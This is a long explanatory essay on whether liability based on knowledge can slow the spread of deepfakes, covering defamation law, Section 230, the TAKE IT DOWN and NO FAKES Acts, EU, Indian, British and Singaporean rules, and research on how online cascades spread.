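# Whether liability based on knowledge can contain viral synthetic media

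## Synthetic media, sharers and liability based on knowledge

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically depicts a real person. The name comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in 2017 began posting videos that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic actors. The forum that grew up around the videos had close to 90,000 subscribers when Reddit shut it in February 2018, according to *Deepfakes, Online Platforms, and a Novel Proposal for Transparency, Collaboration, and Education* (Krishna, 2021). Legislatures have since passed many laws against harmful uses of synthetic media. These laws commonly punish people who knowingly share the material and make websites responsible once someone has told them about it. Whether such rules can contain material that is already spreading depends a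 good deal on what sharers and websites know and when they learn it.

A synthetic likeness is not wrongful in itself. Comedians use the technique to mock politicians, and Apple offers a feature that builds a synthetic voice from the user's own recordings. *Deepfakes* (Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues, 2026) describes this feature among several consensual uses. It also collects legal definitions, most of which depend on realism. New York's statute, for example, covers simulations so close that a layperson could not readily tell them from the real voice or likeness. But a realistic depiction is usually unlawful because of some further fact, such as the lack of the person's consent or an intention to cheat somebody, and a viewer cannot see either in the file.

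How well a viewer can guess whether synthetic media is unlawful depends on the type of harm. Synthetic intimate imagery (AI-generated sexual or nude depictions of a real person, made or shared without consent) comes closest to being unlawful on its face. Anyone can see that the image is sexual, and often who is in it. The image doesn't show whether that person consented, but a caption or the name of a forum may reveal that they didn't.

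Political deception is harder to spot. A clip of a candidate saying something she never said may be a lie meant to swing votes, or a joke that most viewers get. One of Krishna's examples of a useful deepfake is a synthetic Barack Obama that the comedian Jordan Peele used to warn people about the technology. Anyone who reposted a few seconds of it without the explanation would turn the warning into a deception. In fraud cases, a cloned voice asking a relative for money is plainly criminal once you know the voice is false, but until then the request sounds genuine. People who pass on an investment tip from a fake celebrity may well think they are helping their friends.

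Here, a sharer is a person who passes on content that someone else made, by reposting, uploading or messaging it. A cascade is the tree of reshares that descends from one original post. Perry (2021), in *The Law and Economics of Online Republication*, draws it as a black dot surrounded by rings of circles, each representing the extra audience that one person's repost added. Intermediaries are services that host, rank, find or transmit other people's content, and a platform is an intermediary that hosts users' posts.

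### Three standards of liability

Suppose a man uses an app to make a fake nude of a former colleague and posts it. A friend of his, who knows it is fake, reposts it. A stranger sees the repost, assumes the woman posed for the picture and published it herself, and shares it too. All three use the same platform, whose staff have never seen the image. Who is liable for damages or a criminal penalty?

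Under strict liability all four are liable, because nobody's state of mind matters. Under a negligence standard, liability depends on what a reasonable person would have realised. Lawyers speak here of constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who should have known from the circumstances. Actual knowledge is narrower and requires the person to be aware of both the specific content and what makes it unlawful.

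| | Strict liability | Negligence ("should have known") | Actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Friend who knows it is fake | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Stranger who thinks she published it | Liable | Liable if the signs were plain, such as a caption boasting of the app | Not liable |
| Platform | Liable from the moment of upload | Liable if its staff overlooked signs they should have acted on | Liable only after a notice or its own review has identified the image |

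The stranger is a harder case because a rule that requires actual knowledge doesn't make him liable, even though his repost may reach as many people as the friend's and hurt the woman just as much. It also matters what he has to know. If he had taken the picture for a genuine leaked one, he would have been wrong about the AI but right that she never agreed to its publication. He would then escape liability if the law required him to know the picture was fake, but he might not if it only required him to know she hadn't consented.

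Each standard also creates different incentives. A platform under strict liability has to screen everything or stop hosting strangers' posts. A platform that is liable only if it has actual knowledge may be safest if it doesn't check what people post.

### The talebearer and the bookseller

Judges worked out most of this long before the internet, in defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage a reputation. Under their basic rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable "as if he had originally published it", even if they name the original source. The quoted wording comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law that Yale Law Tech (2021) excerpts. Courts often defended the rule with the maxim that talebearers are as bad as talemakers. Perry quotes a more practical reason, that a repetition can threaten the victim's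 reputation as much as the original.

Booksellers and newsagents were held to a less strict standard. Under the Restatement, someone who only delivers another person's words is liable only if he "knows or has reason to know" that they are defamatory. Having reason to know means holding information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact; it does not require a newsagent to read the stock. Some courts required more. In *Osmond v. EWAP, Inc* (Arabian, 1984), a California appeal court threw out a libel claim against a distributor because the plaintiff had not raised a real dispute about malice. Telephone companies, which only carry the words, were not liable.

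Someone who repeated a defamatory statement faced the same standard of liability as its author, but that standard was not always strict. Perry describes the traditional liability of publishers as strict, whereas the Restatement requires at least negligence from anyone who publishes a defamatory statement. Booksellers faced a more lenient standard than authors and repeaters.

It is not obvious which of them a person who presses "share" resembles. She chooses the item, as a talebearer does, but she may add nothing to it and barely think about it. Courts outside the United States have ruled differently on such cases. Perry reports that higher regional courts in Dresden and Frankfurt did not count a bare share on Facebook as a new publication by the sharer. She becomes liable only if she adopts the content as her own, as one user did by adding that the post was too worthy of consideration to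 be withheld. A Zurich court, however, convicted a man in 2017 for clicking "like" on other people's accusations against an animal rights activist.

### How Section 230 changed the rule

In the 1990s American courts began applying the old categories to online services. In 1991 a New York federal court held that CompuServe, which carried a newsletter without reviewing it, was a distributor and so not liable for statements it knew nothing about. Four years later a New York state court held that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened and edited its bulletin boards. Oddly, a service therefore took on more liability by screening its content than by not reviewing it.

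Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its central sentence forbids treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. This clearly overrode the Prodigy decision. But the sentence does not mention distributors, which left open whether a service could still be liable, like a bookseller, once it knew that material was defamatory.

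Kenneth Zeran's case settled the question. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post. A new one appeared the next day, and others followed. By the end of the month, he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the first message on air and urged listeners to call Zeran.

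Zeran argued that his calls had given AOL knowledge of the posts and so made it liable as a distributor. The federal appeals court disagreed. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) reasoned that a distributor is one type of publisher, so the ban on treating AOL as a publisher covered both. He also argued that every notice would require a quick investigation, a legal judgment and an editorial decision, across a volume of posts that no print publisher ever faced. Because a service would risk liability only for leaving a post up, it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", and anyone who disliked a post could send a notice at no cost. In his view, a service that screened its own boards would only gain more knowledge, and therefore more liability. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1998, and many other courts followed the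 appeals court's ruling.

The word "user" in Section 230 got less attention until the Supreme Court of California decided *Barrett v. Rosenthal* in 2006. Ilena Rosenthal, who ran an online discussion group, had posted to two newsgroups an article that somebody had emailed her, accusing a doctor of stalking a Canadian radio producer. The plaintiffs said she kept reposting messages after one of them warned her that the messages were false. The court held that Section 230 protected her anyway, because a user is anyone who uses the service, and it refused to distinguish people who actively repost from those who passively leave things up. It conceded that individuals do not face a platform's volume of posts and are more likely to spread a libel out of malice. It also wrote that immunity for people who intentionally spread libels "has disturbing implications", but it considered any change to the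 law a matter for Congress.

Rosenthal's case shows how hard it can be to determine what a sharer knew. According to Justice Moreno's concurring opinion, she called the radio producer before she posted the article, and the producer confirmed the story. So the plaintiffs' side told her that her material was false, while an apparent witness told her that this part of it was true.

In the fake nude example, Section 230 leaves the maker exposed but gives the other three, including the friend who knew, a defence against most civil claims. The defence does not cover people who materially contribute to the unlawful content, and it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Congress was therefore able to use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to give copyright its own removal procedure, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 to make it a federal crime to publish intimate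 images knowingly and without consent. The defence has also become more expensive to use. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision for making it harder to end such lawsuits early.

European law stayed closer to the rule for booksellers. According to Keystone Law's *Digital Explainer* (2026), a host in Britain is not liable for unlawful posts while it has no actual knowledge that they are illegal, but it must act quickly once it does. The EU's Digital Services Act takes the same approach. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour, and a service keeps it as long as it meets set conditions. The usual procedure is notice and takedown, in which someone complains about specific content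 and the service must remove it or risk liability.

### What has to go right

Liability based on knowledge can slow a cascade in two ways. The first is to deter sharers, which works only if they know that what they are passing on is unlawful and the prospect of a penalty is enough to stop them. Deterring one share also prevents every later share that would have followed from it.

Perry doubts that suing sharers is wise, at least in civil law. Suppose a post does 100 units of harm and the originator could have avoided it at a cost of 30. If he alone must pay, he has good reason not to post. If a court divides the damages equally between him and nine sharers, he expects to pay only 10 and posts anyway. In practice every repost adds harm of its own, but Perry argues that sharing liability still weakens the originator's incentive. He makes exceptions where nobody can identify the originator or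 the originator has no money, and he treats knowingly spreading illegally obtained content as a separate wrong. The first exception may cover many anonymous fakes, which would leave their sharers open to suit.

The other way works through the platform and takes more steps. Somebody has to find the image and report it, which may take a while if it is circulating in a group that the woman cannot see. The platform then has to remove it before most of the viewing happens. The takedown delay is the time from publication to removal, including the wait before anyone complains. The platform also has to remove copies, typically by hash matching, which compares short numerical fingerprints of files to find a known one. Finally, the activity must not simply move to another site or channel, a shift that criminologists call displacement.

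A weakness at any point carries through to the result, because the fractions multiply. In an invented example, victims or others report half of the images, platforms remove 80% of those, 30% of the views are still to come at the moment of removal, and copies and other sites restore 30% of the exposure that removal prevented. The net exposure prevented is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 8%, though none of the four figures looks disastrous alone. Zeran complained on the first day but still had trouble at nearly every one of these points. He and AOL disputed when the first post came down, new posts replaced it, and AOL had no control over the radio station.

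Any exposure the law prevents has to be weighed against over-removal, which is the removal of lawful content because of a legal duty or the fear of liability. Wilkinson predicted a lot of it. The critics whom the California court discussed predicted less, arguing that defamation claims are hard to win and that a service which deleted posts without checking would get a bad name. The lower court in *Barrett* had called the fear of a chilling effect speculative and pointed out that the record held no evidence about the burden. The Supreme Court of California answered that its own conclusion was no more speculative than the critics' faith in the market. That was a fair reply, but neither side had a measurement of over-removal.

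The harm from a mistake also depends on the kind of content. A platform that wrongly deletes a consensual nude may cost an adult performer some income. If a politician's office reports a genuine recording of the politician as a deepfake and the platform deletes it, voters lose a piece of evidence, while the office risks nothing by making the report.

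## What current laws require sharers and platforms to know

The main American removal law covers only intimate images, so a politician's office could not use it against an embarrassing recording. But someone who falsely reports a lawful nude image risks little, because the law sets no penalty for false requests. Other laws and bills cover more kinds of material, and some penalize false reports. They also differ on what a person must know for sharing the material to be illegal.

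### What a sharer must know

The American statute, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), combines a crime with a removal duty for platforms. The crime took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. A person commits the crime by using an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person. If the image is a realistic fake of an adult (a "digital forgery" in the Act's terms), prosecutors must also prove four things:

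- the person did not consent to its publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for fakes of minors. In cases involving minors, prosecutors must prove an intention to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, instead of the four elements above. Threatening to publish a fake is a separate offence. The Act exempts people who pass an image on in good faith to the police, to report it, or to help the person in it. Under the Act, agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one person, does not count as agreeing to its publication.

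Someone who reposts a fake as a joke, without meaning to hurt anybody, still satisfies the harm element if the woman depicted is distressed. For most sharers, the case will therefore depend on whether they acted "knowingly", a word the Act does not define. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that the word typically requires actual awareness of the nature of the material. Courts have sometimes also considered evidence of wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one suspects.

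The Act is less clear about which facts the sharer must know. On a narrow reading, he only needs to know that he is posting the picture, while on a broad one he must also know that it is fake and that the woman did not consent. Prosecutors can argue for the narrow reading because the provision on authentic images covers a publisher who "knew or reasonably should have known" that the person expected privacy, but the consent element for fakes has no such wording. American courts, however, tend to read criminal statutes in the defendant's favour on this point, so the broad reading seems more likely to prevail. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" in a child pornography statute applied to the performer's age, although the grammar suggested otherwise.

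If it does, the stranger in the earlier example, who thinks the woman published the picture herself, commits no crime. The sharer who takes the fake for a genuine leak is a harder case, because the Act puts forgeries and authentic images under separate offences. His lawyer could argue that he committed neither, because the image wasn't authentic and he didn't know it was forged. A court might well reject this argument, but the Act's wording allows it.

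The law does not define "publish" either. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could follow the dictionary and decide that sending an image to one other person is not publishing it. At least one federal court has taken a wider view and treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing, though under a different section of the same communications statute. If courts follow the dictionary, the crime will not cover a picture that travels from phone to phone, one recipient at a time. The definition of a forgery also excludes crude fakes, because a reasonable person must find the image, "viewed as a whole", indistinguishable from an authentic one. A defendant might also argue that a realistic fake with a prominent "AI-generated" label falls outside the definition.

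English law avoids several of these problems. Since January 2024, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has made it a crime to intentionally share an intimate image that shows "or appears to show" someone who does not consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that the person does. The sharer's belief about the image's origin is irrelevant, so mistaking a fake for a leak is no excuse. A mistake about consent is an excuse only if it was reasonable, which brings the offence close to a negligence standard. The stranger could rely on an exemption for people who reasonably believe that the woman had already consented to the picture's public release, but probably not if the caption said it was made with a nudifying app. The maximum sentence is six months in prison for the basic offence, and two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or sought sexual gratification.

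In October 2024, South Korea extended liability to people who view or possess sexual deepfakes. Anyone who possesses, buys, stores or views one faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. Legislators removed the word "knowingly" from the bill before the final vote. But Korean criminal law generally requires awareness of the facts that make up an offence, so someone who opens a file without knowing what is in it should still have a defence, though a much weaker one if they keep the file afterwards.

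These laws deal with sexual images. The NO FAKES Act, an American bill, would go further and give every person a property right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, which could cover cloned singing voices, fake advertisements and political clips. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, although some senators doubted that it protected legitimate speech well enough, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

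Under the version the committee sent to the full Senate, published by the U.S. Congress on 24 June, an individual would be liable only if he actually knew that the material was an unauthorised replica or wilfully avoided knowing it. He would also escape liability if he took the material down as soon as feasible after learning the truth. The stranger would owe nothing unless he left his repost up after, say, the woman wrote to him. If he did, he would owe her $5,000 per work or her actual losses plus his profits, whichever was greater. In effect, victims could send takedown notices to sharers as well as to platforms. Section 230 would be no defence, because the bill defines its provisions as intellectual property law.

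The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, covers only sexual fakes and has a lower knowledge threshold. It would let victims sue people who knew the victim had not consented or who recklessly disregarded that possibility.

### What starts a platform's clock

A platform needs to know very little before the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty applies. The duty begins with a valid request, which must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The statement must include any relevant information that would help the platform determine whether the person depicted consented. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request.

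Only the person in the image, or someone she has authorised, can make the takedown request that starts the 48-hour deadline. A bystander's report doesn't start it, and neither does a moderator seeing the picture. A fake can therefore circulate for three weeks in a group that the woman cannot see while the platform complies with the Act.

The duty applies to services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly select their own content, such as a streaming service with a comment section. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms among the services that may be covered.

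Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies" within the same 48 hours. The FTC's guide for businesses says victims do not need to report the duplicates themselves. What counts as reasonable remains uncertain, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act. The word "identical" appears to leave out cropped or recoloured versions, and it is hard to see how a copy uploaded later could count as "known". The FTC only suggests that platforms consider hash matching to stop removed images from reappearing.

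The Act's removal duty probably covers fakes, but the wording leaves some doubt. The criminal part of the Act distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", and the removal part mentions only the former. The Congressional Research Service considers both interpretations possible. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC's guidance treats fakes as covered.

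Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) reported that its chairman wrote to 15 companies the week before, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests, and its staff have since prepared a warning letter for services they suspect of breaking the rules. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a hundred of them would cost a platform about $5.3 million, a trivial amount for Meta but enough that it could put a small forum out of business.

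A platform that the FTC sues may try to invoke Section 230, because the Act doesn't explain how the two laws interact. The FTC could answer that Congress implicitly made an exception. Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal charges. For the new crime, Congress extended an older defence that covers services that merely provide access to a network, but this defence does not protect a company that owns or controls the facility used for the violation. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the platform knowingly published the image. A valid request that the platform received and ignored would be useful evidence.

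EU law ties the duty more directly to knowledge. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host that gains actual knowledge of illegal content must act "expeditiously" to keep its safe harbour. In claims for damages, it can also lose protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent, a standard closer to constructive knowledge. Article 16 requires every host to accept notices from anyone, including bystanders, but a notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent reader could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report of a fake nude that includes the woman's denial of consent may well meet this test. A report that a campaign video is defamatory often won't, because someone must first work out whether the video is false, satirical or fair comment. A host that loses the safe harbour is not automatically liable, since national law determines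 what it owes and to whom.

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects intermediaries, and the Supreme Court held in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) that actual knowledge meant a court order or a government notification, so a victim's notice was not enough. Dalal and Dutta (2026), in *Web 2.0 Solutions for Web 3.0 Problems*, object that the damage from a deepfake is often permanent by the time a victim obtains an order. A week after their article appeared, the government issued rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. Platforms now have three hours to comply with an order, down from 36, and two hours, down from 24, to act when a person complains about an intimate or impersonating image of herself, for which she needs no order. The complaint rule answers a good part of the objection for victims of synthetic intimate imagery, but it leaves moderators hardly any time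 to check whether a complaint is true.

The table compares the duties of platforms. It includes Singapore's election law, which lets the official who runs the election order the removal of fakes of candidates.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Sanction | Protection against false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Signed request from the person depicted or her representative | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | No counter-notice, no penalty for false requests |
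| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Notice from the right holder's side, or a court order | As soon as technically and practically feasible | $25,000 per work after good-faith efforts to comply, otherwise up to $750,000, or actual losses if greater | Counter-notice; at least $25,000 for each knowingly false notice |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Notice that makes the illegality plain, or other knowledge | "Expeditiously" | Loss of safe harbour; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act's duties | Reasons for the removal, appeals, suspension of habitual false complainants |
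| 2026 rules (India) | Official order, or complaint from the person depicted | 3 hours or 2 hours | Loss of safe harbour | Appeal to a government committee |
| Election deepfake law (Singapore) | Direction from the returning officer | Set in the direction | Fine of up to S$1 million | Penalties for candidates who make false declarations |

Britain's original Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they are aware of it, but sets no fixed deadline. In February 2026 the government announced that it would legislate to make platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

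### Who bears the risk of a false report

The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith because the facts or circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. No matching clause protects a platform that leaves an image up after examining a request and honestly deciding that it is false. If moderators gave a request only a 1% chance of being justified, and the FTC found and fined every mistake, refusing the request would carry an expected penalty of about $530, while granting it would carry none. Real enforcement will catch far fewer mistakes, but few individual posts are worth even a small fraction of $530 to a platform.

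The FTC seems to accept that some requests will fail, because its guide tells platforms to explain to people why they did not remove something. But the Act gives the person who posted the image no right to a counter-notice, a formal objection that asks for the content to be restored. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics raised this point before the Act became law. If somebody forged a request in an adult performer's name, she could lose a lawful video, and the Act would give her no procedure for getting it back.

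The NO FAKES Act would provide a counter-notice process. After receiving a counter-notice, a platform would have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the material, and could not restore it if the complainant had sued. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm's analysis, describes the process as "policed at both ends". A person who knowingly misrepresented the facts in a notice or counter-notice would owe $25,000, or the actual losses and legal costs if those were greater. Failing to consider the bill's exceptions in good faith before sending a notice would count as a knowing misrepresentation.

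In practice, the process would demand more of the person who posted the material than of the complainant. The complainant must provide a signature, which may be electronic, and a statement of good faith. The person who posted the material must sign on paper before a notary, give an address and telephone number, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform then sends a copy of this response to the complainant. An anonymous satirist contesting a removal would therefore have to identify himself to the politician he had mocked, and his clip would be offline for at least two weeks of the campaign.

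European procedure gives more protection to the person who posted the material. The DSA requires hosts to give reasons for a removal, and all but the smallest platforms must offer an internal appeal and cooperate with out-of-court dispute bodies. Platforms must also suspend processing of notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

### Duties that begin before any notice

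A notice can come too late even if the platform acts on it quickly. In August 2018 an unknown person used a Romanian classifieds site to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, the site's owner, removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

Russmedia had done about as well as could be expected under the ordinary rules for hosts. But on 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the woman's favour under data protection law, holding that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publishing, such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as claims about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person they concern. If not, it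 must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. It must also take security measures against such advertisements being copied to other sites, and it cannot use the hosting safe harbour to excuse a breach of these duties.

Synthetic intimate imagery likewise uses a person's likeness and suggests something false about them. It is unclear how far the ruling extends, though, because it concerned a marketplace for advertisements whose terms of use gave the owner broad rights to copy and distribute users' posts. A social network that publishes millions of posts an hour could argue that its role is different, and that checking each post would conflict with the DSA's ban on general monitoring duties. If courts apply the ruling to social networks, the absence of a notice will no longer protect a platform from claims in Europe over intimate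 fakes.

The DSA itself contains a milder duty of this kind. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from their recommendation systems. Dalal and Dutta want India to adopt this model and write that platforms can face liability under it without any takedown notice. This is true of fines for poor risk management, but neglecting these duties does not by itself make a platform liable to the victim of a particular fake.

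India's rules require the largest platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, verify the answer by technical means and label the material. Dalal and Dutta, commenting on an earlier draft of the rules, compare the declaration to an honesty box, since a person who wants to deceive will not declare the upload synthetic. Sharers who did not know a clip was fake could still learn it from the label, provided the platform's detector caught the clip.

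Under the American bill, once a platform that hosts users' uploads has processed a valid notice, it would have to remove later public uploads that match the reported file's fingerprint. It would have no other duty to monitor. Voluntarily using a removal tool would not, on its own, give a platform actual knowledge of a violation, which avoids a repeat of the Prodigy decision.

### Political deepfakes and the First Amendment

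Singapore bans digitally made or altered election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something he did not say or do. The ban runs from the day the election is formally called until the polls close, and it covers reposts as well as originals, whether they flatter or harm the candidate. A candidate can ask the returning officer to act, but he risks a fine or the loss of his seat if he knowingly makes a false declaration. An individual who ignores a direction to take down a post faces up to a year in prison, and the direction makes it hard for him to claim that nobody told him the clip was fake.

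California tried something similar and failed in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, published a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. In September he signed two bills on the subject, and Kohls sued the same day.

The first law, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content "with malice", which meant knowing that it was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. Despite this demanding knowledge standard, Judge John Mendez, of a federal trial court in Sacramento, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The First Amendment protects much political speech that the speaker knows is false, unless it falls into a category such as defamation or fraud. AB 2839 extended beyond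 those categories to content that was merely likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. It also required a label on satire in text so large that it could have filled the screen. Mendez, who called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in his first ruling, thought that rebuttal and existing remedies would restrict less speech.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content after users reported it. The social network X and the video site Rumble joined the challenge to it. Mendez held in August 2025 that Section 230 overrode the law, so he did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

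*Kohls v. Bonta* leaves room for narrower laws. A trial court's reasoning does not bind other courts, and states can still punish fraud, defamation and lies about where or when to vote. The Section 230 ruling restricts only the states, so Congress could impose a similar duty on platforms, although that duty would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Laws on intimate images are easier to defend under the First Amendment. By May 2025, the highest courts of six states had upheld laws against sharing such images without consent, according to the Congressional Research Service, partly because those laws required a guilty state of mind and exempted matters of public concern. But none of those laws had a removal procedure like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

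The NO FAKES Act would leave state laws on election replicas in force and also let candidates send takedown notices over political clips themselves. Someone like Kohls would have to rely on the bill's exception for satire and parody, because labelling the video as AI-made would not be a defence.

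## How synthetic media spreads

The number of later shares the law prevents by deterring one person depends on how the media spreads from account to account. Suppose a celebrity posts a fake video and ten thousand fans repost it from her account. Hardly anyone reposts it from the fans, so deterring one fan prevents almost no further shares. If the video instead passes through a long chain of small accounts, deterring one person early in the chain may prevent thousands of later shares.

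Researchers have reconstructed a very large number of cascades, mostly on Twitter (now X) and mostly from before ordinary users could make a convincing fake. Fewer studies cover AI-generated posts, which are harder for researchers to find.

### Measuring a cascade

The size of a cascade is the number of accounts in it, including the original poster. Its depth is the number of steps from the original post to the most distant reshare, and its breadth is the largest number of accounts at any one depth. Depth can mislead because a huge broadcast with a single stray line of reshares counts as deep. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) therefore proposed structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the cascade. For a cascade of n accounts, it is the sum of d(i, j) over all ordered pairs, divided by n(n − 1), where d(i,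 j) is the number of steps between accounts i and j.

If 100 people all reshare a post directly from the original poster, the cascade has a depth of 1, a breadth of 100 and a structural virality of 1.98, because each sharer is one step from the original poster and two steps from every other sharer. If each person instead reshares from the one before, the depth is 100, the breadth is 1 and the structural virality is 34. The structural virality of a pure broadcast stays close to 2 however large it grows, whereas that of a cascade that spreads from person to person rises with its size.

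Outsiders can rarely see these trees directly. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that platform data typically credit every reshare to the original poster, so a long chain looks the same as a broadcast. Some researchers try to infer where each sharer found the item. Goel and colleagues assumed that each sharer had copied it from the followed account that had posted it most recently, and they estimated that this method was about 95% accurate. Their estimate was for Twitter in 2011 and 2012, when people mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow.

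### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence on how falsehoods spread comes from *The spread of true and false news online*. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) collected about 126,000 cascades, or chains of retweets, involving about 3 million people on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They searched for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking websites, then traced each reply back to the post it answered and to that post's retweets. They counted any factual claim as news, including one made in a photograph.

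True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades commonly spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Accounts that spread falsehoods had fewer followers and were less active than those that spread true stories, so differences between the accounts could not explain the pattern. People were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, even with the original poster's characteristics held constant. The pattern remained after automated accounts were removed from the data.

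Fact-checkers may pick unusually popular rumours, so three students investigated another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical to those for the fact-checked rumours. Vosoughi and colleagues also compared rumours with what users had seen in the previous 60 days and found that false rumours were more novel than true ones. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. Novelty might help a striking deepfake spread too, though the comparison could not establish that it caused the retweets.

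The false cascades were larger, deeper and broader than the true ones. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) showed that the differences in depth and breadth were a by-product of size. Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they contain. When true and false stories had reached the same number of people, the shapes of their cascades were indistinguishable. Falsehoods spread further because people were more willing to pass them on, not because they travelled by a different route.

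In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander argues that restraining accounts with huge followings, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains, would slow true and false stories equally. He prefers measures that make people less likely to share falsehoods in particular, such as asking them to consider accuracy first. Liability for people who knowingly share unlawful material is in principle a similarly targeted measure. It should reduce the sharing of that material without reducing the sharing of lawful material, provided that sharers can tell the two apart.

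Not everyone agrees that falsehoods have the advantage. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* estimates that, in their first hours on Twitter, true articles reached far more users who were likely to believe them than false articles did, because more people saw the true articles and a larger share of those people believed them. But that analysis covered a limited number of top-trending articles and counted likely believers, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues counted retweets of every kind of rumour, so both findings could be right.

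### Broadcasts and person-to-person spread

Links posted on Twitter rarely go viral in the sense of spreading like an epidemic, with each person infecting a few others. Goel and colleagues examined roughly a billion cascades, each beginning when someone posted a link to a video, image, news story or petition. The average cascade had 1.3 accounts in it, so ten original posts led to only about three reshares in total. About 99% of postings were either originals or reshares by the original poster's immediate followers. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 accounts. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012) had earlier found very similar patterns in seven online settings, including networked games, in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*.

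The rare large cascades came in every form between a pure broadcast and a many-branched tree, but images and videos were usually close to broadcasts. Even among those with 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3, where the minimum is about 2. Petitions scored between 7 and 8. Size and structural virality were essentially uncorrelated for images and videos, so the biggest ones had mostly grown through a bigger broadcast. Goel and colleagues suspected that celebrities were responsible, since they have enormous followings and like to post pictures. Images, videos, news and petitions still had different shapes when Juul and Ugander compared cascades of equal size.

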